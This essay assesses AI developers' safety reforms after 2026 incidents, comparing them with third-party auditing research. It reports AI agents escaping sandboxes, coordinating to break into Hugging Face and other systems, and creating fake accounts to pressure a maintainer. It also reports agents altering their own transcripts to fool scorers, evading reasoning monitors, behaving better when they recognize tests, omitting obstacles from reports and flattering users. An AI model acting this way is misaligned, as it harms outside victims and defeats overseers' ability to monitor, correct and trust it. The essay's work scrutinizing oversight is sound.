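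Stated reasons are more useful as evidence when people risk a loss by giving them. Kokotajlo's explanation for resigning deserves weight because he was ready to lose most of his family's wealth to stay free to give it. In August 2024 he estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. But Fortune (2024) noted that he could not speak for everyone who had resigned and only suspected that they shared his view.

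Some staff give reasons for resigning that are sincere but hard to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". 10News reported that he also suggested it was difficult to ensure that the organization's principles truly guided its actions. This is a criticism of policy–practice decoupling, which he was well placed to see. Senior employees of OpenAI and xAI resigned in the same week, but Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) noted that the exact reasons varied, so the resignations do not amount to several people reporting the same fault.

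Departures of safety staff do harm whatever their cause. When the people most willing to object resign in protest, those who remain may agree with management more often. A later fall in complaints could reflect this change in staff rather than any improvement in what the company does.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Former OpenAI employees who said nothing before May 2024 may have been content, or they may have been protecting their equity. Contracts are only one reason people stay silent. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many who declined cited confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or privacy concerns. Some who agreed would not let the researchers record them.

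An outside body could learn more by sending the same anonymous survey every year to the safety staff of each large developer. It could ask whether they had the computing power to finish required tests, whether anyone had overruled them before a launch, and whether they would feel safe reporting a violation. The survey would cover people who stay as well as those who leave, and a developer that refused to let its staff take part would have to explain why.

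## Changes to training and testing after an incident

Changes to how a developer trains and tests its models address the danger more directly than a new committee or policy does, but they are harder for outsiders to check because they happen on the company's own computers. OpenAI's response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is unusually well documented. The company announced its measures in stages between August and November, and a second escape in September showed how some of them worked in practice.

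### The break-in and the warnings before it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. It gave the tasks to agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a job in many steps. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it puts on its products to measure the models' full abilities.

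About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and to a user of another service.

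The test contributed to the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

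OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken control of a shared internal service, took the service offline and repaired it. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had rebuilt the message board and reached the internet again. OpenAI noticed on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

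OpenAI had alerts before the break-in, but no rule requiring people to stop the test when they did not understand what an alert meant. The leaders handling the July 5 incident also did not know about the message board. OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The summary says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says they "could have".

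### The measures of August 18

OpenAI announced its first large set of reforms on August 18. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones. It also required stronger sandboxes for code written by models and tighter limits on network access for risky jobs. OpenAI said that a significant number of jobs would stay paused until staff moved them to the new environments, and that safety research would move first.

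The break-in was only one reason for the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said that the company's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety framework called for precautions during development in that case. The pause therefore partly fulfilled an earlier commitment, which is good evidence that the framework had some effect on OpenAI's decisions but weaker evidence of what the company learned from the break-in.

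In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces, roughly a word or part of a word. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

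This rule is the most direct response to what went wrong on June 27, because staff now need a reason to let a test continue rather than a reason to stop it. The rule still allows a long time for agents that work this fast. In July, more than 50 of them found the message board within a few hours of the first message.

OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had focused on models its own staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It had not covered the July tests at all. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes additional computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored work uses.

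OpenAI claims that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This does show that the signs were there to find. But the company had improved its monitor using what it learned from investigating this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system would catch an incident that looks different. It is no evidence of whether the people paged would have stopped the run.

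OpenAI also used this kind of replay before putting one long-running model back into internal use. It recreated situations in which the model had earlier misbehaved and found that new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. It judged the missed cases to be minor. Replaying past failures is a sensible minimum test for any repair, because a repair that fails it has not fixed the problem.

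Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the August measures when the company announced them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined how the agents behaved, but their review did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. Because OpenAI's report and the independent one were both published on August 26, a reader who saw both could easily have assumed that METR and Redwood had verified the remedies.

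### The second escape

On September 20, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions. It contacted a public chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

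| | July 2026 | September 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from reaching the internet to the alert that ended the activity | About 11 days | Within 15 minutes |
| Response to the alert | OpenAI began stopping the test runs the same day | Automatic shutdown failed; staff stopped the run after about two and a half hours |
| Known effect outside OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face and accounts elsewhere | The model contacted a public chatbot |

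The August measures partly worked. Containment failed, because a model again reached the internet when OpenAI believed it could not. Detection was far better, with an alert within 15 minutes. A company that had expanded its monitoring only on paper would have been unlikely to get an alert that quickly, so this is some of the strongest evidence that the monitoring reform was substantive.

Stopping the model went less well. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, the August rule would have required staff to pause the run about 45 minutes after the escape, unless they could show that the alert was false. The run lasted about two hours and 48 minutes, which is much shorter than 11 days but nearly four times as long as the rule would have allowed. OpenAI had written in its August report that it was still working on automatic termination for cases where staff did not respond, so the September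 failure occurred in a part of the repair that was new or unfinished.

Two incidents are a small sample, and they differed in ways unrelated to reform. Hundreds of agents pooled their work in July, while the September report describes one agent with a harmless question. A group that large trying to break into other companies might have done serious damage in two hours and 48 minutes.

Better monitoring also makes incident counts misleading. Suppose ten models escape in a year and the company notices one in ten, so it reports one escape. After a reform, only four escape, but the company notices three in four and reports three. Reported escapes have tripled, although actual escapes have fallen by 60 percent. If outsiders punish every new report, developers will look less carefully.

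Judging a reform also requires separating the date of an incident from the date of its disclosure. TechSpot listed several cases that became public in September, including one in which an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. That happened in June, before the reforms, so it is evidence of slow reporting rather than of their failure; the Australian authorities heard about it only in September. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another delay, after a model had taken over a wiki as a message board for agents. OpenAI has since promised a framework for disclosing such incidents, and the dates in its future reports will show whether disclosure gets faster.

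### A second pause and the idea of a safety case

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause, which ended on October 1, covered more activities than the August one, and OpenAI said in advance what had to happen before work resumed. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company had to verify that it had closed the gap and complete further red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new training run. This sacrificed the computing power already used on that model, although a company might also abandon a model that was disappointing in other ways.

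In explaining the escape, OpenAI wrote that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used such cases to argue that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting.

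A simple safety case for a training run might begin with the claim that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. It would support this with narrower claims that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitoring will notice if it does, and that somebody will then stop it in time. Each of these needs its own evidence, such as the results of a red-team exercise or a shutdown drill. Separating the claims is useful because an incident can prove a particular one wrong. In September, monitoring noticed the model reaching the internet, so the claim about detection was right but the claim about internet access was wrong. The response then failed at stopping the model, a step not mentioned in the part of the assumption that OpenAI quoted.

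Safety cases can also go wrong by treating safeguards as independent. Suppose a model escapes in one run out of 100, and monitoring misses one escape in 20. If the two failures are unrelated, an undetected escape happens once in 2,000 runs. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If it can hide half of its escapes from monitoring, an undetected escape happens once in 200 runs, ten times as often.

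A safety case that relies on reading a model's transcripts has to show that the model cannot rewrite them. METR found that the July agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions because they believed the scorer would read those records. They altered parts of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

On September 28 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models can behave unexpectedly at each new level of ability. That is a fair warning, but outsiders so far have no standard for judging when a safety case fails. OpenAI described the guidelines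 as initial best practices that it expected to change. It could most usefully publish an example of a training run that it delayed because the safety case was too weak.

### The controls announced by November

OpenAI rebuilt its training environment so that frontier models no longer have live internet access, and had its strongest models look for ways out. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, has sections on how these red-teaming agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks meant to be separate. Because these results could have embarrassed the company, they are more informative than a statement that the new environment passed its tests. They also suggest that more gaps remain.

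In November the company described a system for tracking and stopping every job in which its research computers run a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It is built to work when other systems fail, and if Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops too. This directly addresses the September failure, in which a broken shutdown system left the model running.

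The 35 seconds start only after a person or program decides to stop the job. In September, the alert and its acknowledgment took about 18 minutes. If Control Room had been available and the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately decided to stop the run, the escape would have ended in under 19 minutes. A faster switch would have saved almost no time if that person had spent two hours wondering whether the alert was serious. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that jobs now stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which would remove that hesitation as long as the automatic stop works.

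In the overview it published on November 18, OpenAI added a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. This closes a gap in the older system, which concentrated on release. But a review before staff use would not have caught the July agents, because they were still in testing, when only the containment and monitoring of research apply.

| Measure | Cost to OpenAI | How easily OpenAI could reverse it | What outsiders can verify | What happened afterward |
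|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause and hold on the largest run, August | Delayed training, in an amount OpenAI did not state | Very easily; it was temporary by design | Only the announcement | Another model reached the internet a month later |
| Stronger isolation, August | Engineering work and weeks of paused research | With some effort, since staff had rebuilt the systems | Only OpenAI's description | It failed on September 20 |
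| Wider monitoring, August | About 20% of the computing power being monitored | Easily, and perhaps without anyone outside noticing | Alert times, when OpenAI reports an incident | It raised an alert within 15 minutes on September 20 |
| Second pause, September | Up to 11 days of the most advanced work, and one abandoned run | Easily, once OpenAI judged that its own conditions were met | The dates and the stated conditions | Red-teaming found further weaknesses |
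| Offline training and Control Room, by November | Engineering work and less realistic training on web tasks | With some effort for the systems; easily for the policy | OpenAI's descriptions, including some unflattering test results | Too recent to judge |

OpenAI does well when judged by what it gave up, since few companies would sacrifice a fifth of their scarce computing power for appearances. In December it also said that pausing had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That is plausible, although the company has an obvious incentive to say so. But OpenAI has never said how much the pauses delayed any model, and *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, an August report by Axios, pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping.

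The changes are weakest on outside verification. In November OpenAI invited Cathedral, a security company, to attack its defenses alongside its own teams. Cathedral's researchers may well find flaws that employees would miss, but OpenAI announced the exercise as a partnership and quoted Cathedral's chief executive praising OpenAI. An inspection is more convincing if the inspector can publish a bad result. OpenAI could invite an outside inspector to trigger a false alarm without warning and publish how long the model kept running.

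### What the next model was like

Containment and monitoring limit the damage a badly behaved model can do. After July, OpenAI also promised to train its models to recognize broken or impossible tasks and to ask for clarification or stop safely instead of looking for a workaround. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, gives an early indication of the results.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, which is the kind of improvement the reforms were supposed to produce. The new models scored about the same on most other alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

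This last result is discouraging because an agent that cannot find a file and doesn't say so resembles the original problem, an agent that cannot solve a task and looks for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. That is a reasonable fix for Codex customers, but the July break-in happened in a test that ran without the instructions OpenAI gives its products. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests can fall more than a hundredfold when the normal product instructions and software are added, so good behavior in the product is poor evidence of how a model will behave in the laboratory.

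The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), contains two further warnings. The model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated, so its better conduct in simulated workplaces may partly reflect that recognition. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and OpenAI's biggest reform relies heavily on such monitors. OpenAI could carry out the reform sincerely and in full, and it could still become less effective with each new model, which would be means–ends decoupling.

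OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, but outsiders would need results from the same evasion test, run the same way on every new model, to judge whether the monitoring is keeping up.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's models also attacked real targets in 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Separately, Anthropic found that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations, according to TechSpot.

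Anthropic's first public position was more relaxed than OpenAI's. The day after OpenAI announced its August pause, Axios reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. That may be true of models in ordinary use, but it offers little assurance about a test that switches the cyber safeguards off, as the UK institute's did. OpenAI had just admitted that its tests, too, were less guarded than its products.

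Anthropic's tone had changed by October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That is strong language for a company to use about its own product, and it makes the next such incident harder to dismiss as a technical mishap. But Anthropic gave up far more at the end of November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause would not have prevented either of these incidents, because it applied to release and both took place during testing.

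Anthropic's case has stronger outside verification than OpenAI's because the institute that witnessed the attack also investigated it. The institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said, when researchers asked it separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Training a model to recognize harm would therefore not be enough.

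The institute also tested newer Claude models, which attacked less often. This would be the best evidence of improvement at either company, except that the newer models also wrote more often that they were being tested. Suppose an old model attacks in 40 percent of runs. A new one recognizes half of the runs as tests and never attacks in those, but still attacks in 40 percent of the others. Its overall rate is 20 percent, although it is just as likely to attack when it does not recognize a test. It helps to limit the comparison to runs in which the model did not mention a test, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

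The people who ran the tests were partly responsible in these cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's tests, including reusing a credential that another company's agent had left in public. Nobody had told the agents explicitly what they were allowed to do on the open internet, which the institute regards as a possible contributing cause, according to OpenAI. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up a test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Even after rebuilding its own laboratory, a developer can remain exposed if it lends its models to testers with weaker defenses. Its contracts with testers should require the same containment and power to stop a run as in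 its own laboratory.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Outsiders can more easily follow a problem in a consumer product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. Users posted examples within hours, and on April 28 OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

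OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The results of the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression, and it launched the update anyway. As with the alert of June 27, 2026, people noticed something odd, and the company's procedures gave it too little weight.

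The company promised to treat behavioral problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions of the model, add a trial phase for volunteers and explain each update better.

Some of these changes can be traced. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, included a sycophancy test in which lower scores are better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also sampled real conversations and found that sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. The second measurement is especially useful because it measures how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, where there is little to indicate to the model that it is being tested.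 In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for future models.

The promise to block launches is much harder to check. The company publishes system cards only for models it releases, so outsiders cannot tell whether a tester's unease has stopped an update since. The commercial pressure also remains. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers.

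Rolling back the update was easy for OpenAI, since it already had the previous version. But hundreds of millions of people could see whether the rollback had happened and would have noticed quickly if the flattery had returned, much as the customers in Meyer and Rowan's example could inspect an automobile. People outside the company can't watch a training run, so when a model misbehaves during one, they depend on the developer's monitors to detect it and on the developer to report it.

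## Outside auditors and evaluators

Outside auditors can examine unpublished material, such as transcripts of a model's behavior, results the company left out of its system card, and the reasoning behind a release. Preparing this material for them can also reveal problems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed that the search had missed some tests with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

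The company being audited usually chooses the auditor, pays for the work, decides which documents to hand over and may edit the report. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Even an honest auditor can write a misleading report if the company supplies only favorable documents.

An auditor checks whether the company followed its policy, so an audit can uncover policy–practice decoupling, such as a skipped test. An evaluator tries to find out whether the model is dangerous, for example by attempting to get its help making a biological weapon. Only the evaluation is likely to uncover means–ends decoupling.

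### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence that an audit's design can change conduct comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

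Prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). From 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

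In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so no plant could choose a lenient one. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

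Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The old audits were badly wrong. Auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boilers, but the back-checks showed that 59 percent were above it. The auditors tended to report readings just below the limit.

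| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

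The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so better auditors cannot explain the whole improvement.

Plants in the new system also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per liter, compared with an average reading of 191 and a legal limit of 30.

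Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits probably changed what plants did because a bad report could lead to severe penalties.

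A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

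Evidence of this kind is rare because companies normally choose their own auditors. If companies with strict auditors behave better, the reason may be that well-behaved companies are more willing to hire strict auditors. The Gujarat experiment randomly assigned plants to an audit system, used a second measurement to check whether auditors had reported truthfully, and tracked the effect on pollution itself. When Duflo and colleagues published the results, they knew of no reform in force anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

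### Which factory auditors find more violations

Many large brands rely on private auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what affects the number of violations these auditors report. According to their 2021 summary, they analyzed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when someone on the audit team had visited that supplier before. Less experienced or less trained teams also reported fewer, as did all-male teams.

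Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the one in Gujarat. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better factories, for instance, and a supplier may have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed the ones from the first. But the finding about payment agrees with the experiment's and covers many more workplaces.

The finding about earlier visits creates a dilemma for AI developers. An evaluator needs months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, and few people have that knowledge. But an evaluator who has worked with the same staff for a year may find it harder to criticize them. A developer could keep the same evaluation organization for continuity but change some of the people on each visit.

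### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from less pervasive misalignment.

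Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They drew much less confidence from Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

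An outsider who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be badly misinformed, because the reason a model is safe also matters. If it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic could carry more of the protection over to the next model if it came from strong monitoring instead.

METR's reviewers described their review of Anthropic's risk report as relatively lightweight. They saw the internal version of the report but no other internal evidence, so they could not check whether Anthropic had left evidence out, only whether the evidence it presented supported its conclusions.

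Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments, but said none of its conclusions changed. The publication of such a critical review is evidence in Anthropic's favor, since a company that wanted only an endorsement would have had good reason to block it.

Even an unused veto is a problem, because outsiders can't tell whether any reviews were blocked. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews of AI models, five favorable and five critical, and companies block three of the critical ones. The public would see five favorable reviews out of seven and conclude that 71 percent of the models did well, when only half did.

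Anthropic announced better terms five days before METR's review came out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. They also need enough expertise to know how tests go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their published conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

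METR published the first results on November 5. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might speed up competitors' work.

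This is a reasonable concern, because evidence of what makes AI research faster could help a competitor speed up its own. But the concern may also coincide with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell which passages Anthropic would have removed for competitive reasons alone. METR partly addressed this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could go further by letting a second body with no stake in the company, such as a government institute, read the full version and check that the redactions fit the stated reason.

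The October and November reviews also show that a report without redactions is not necessarily more open. Anthropic redacted nothing in October, when METR saw one document. In November, Anthropic redacted a great deal, and readers learned less about the evidence behind the assessment, but METR had seen far more and had a much better basis for its conclusions.

METR used this access for a second review, which covered what Anthropic's August report said about AI automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on July 15. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based that decision on what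 it expected from future models, so the timing does not prove that METR influenced it.

There is clearer evidence of influence from earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on how the two versions differed. It said it would review the report again if the final changes materially affected its opinion. Because METR published both versions, anyone can see what it thought before and after the company responded.

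### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, such as what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13.

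That period covered the attack on Hugging Face but left out some of the most important events before and after it. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The seven questions also didn't cover how training had produced the behavior, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies would work. An investigator can answer every agreed question correctly without telling outsiders what they most want to know, which is whether it could happen again.

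Within these limits, OpenAI gave METR generous access. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. For the first visit, OpenAI supplied part of a set of about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data it had received was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had already shared. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data.

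METR then tested whether the new set was complete. It took 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, because METR used one source to test another instead of accepting OpenAI's word. But OpenAI had supplied both sources, so this is a weaker test than a fresh measurement by someone else.

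The team also depended on OpenAI to analyze the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed.

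METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, while the confidential version had more than 100. METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it reported that any such redactions were marked in the text.

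In a footnote, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said these concerns had affected some of their judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

The footnote is an unusually frank admission of a conflict of interest that refusing payment does not remove. METR needs developers to grant it access again, much as pollution auditors in Gujarat needed plants to rehire them. Developers therefore have some of the influence over METR that the plants had over their auditors, even if they pay it nothing.

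### Proposals for stronger checks

Before its visit to OpenAI, METR had proposed a much broader investigation for serious incidents. According to The Decoder, it would cover the agents' behavior, the root cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, and whether the developer's remedies would reliably fix it. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. Its work at OpenAI was one of these narrower investigations. By METR's standard, OpenAI's response remains incomplete until someone independent has examined the cause and the remedies.

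METR has also tried a regular assessment that does not depend on an incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Assessing several developers in the same month makes it harder for one of them to choose a convenient moment. But participation was voluntary, so a developer with more to hide could have declined.

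Six evaluators embedded at Anthropic for months can notice things that nobody thought to put on a list of questions. Spending that long with the company's staff may also make them more sympathetic to it. EconoTimes quoted Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

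| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full investigation after an incident | It looks for the cause and tests the remedy | It may take months, and the developer can refuse |
| Regular assessment of several developers | It allows comparisons and does not wait for an incident | The developers least willing to take part may be the riskiest |
| Evaluators who work inside the company | They can follow up on what they happen to notice | They may grow close to the staff they assess |

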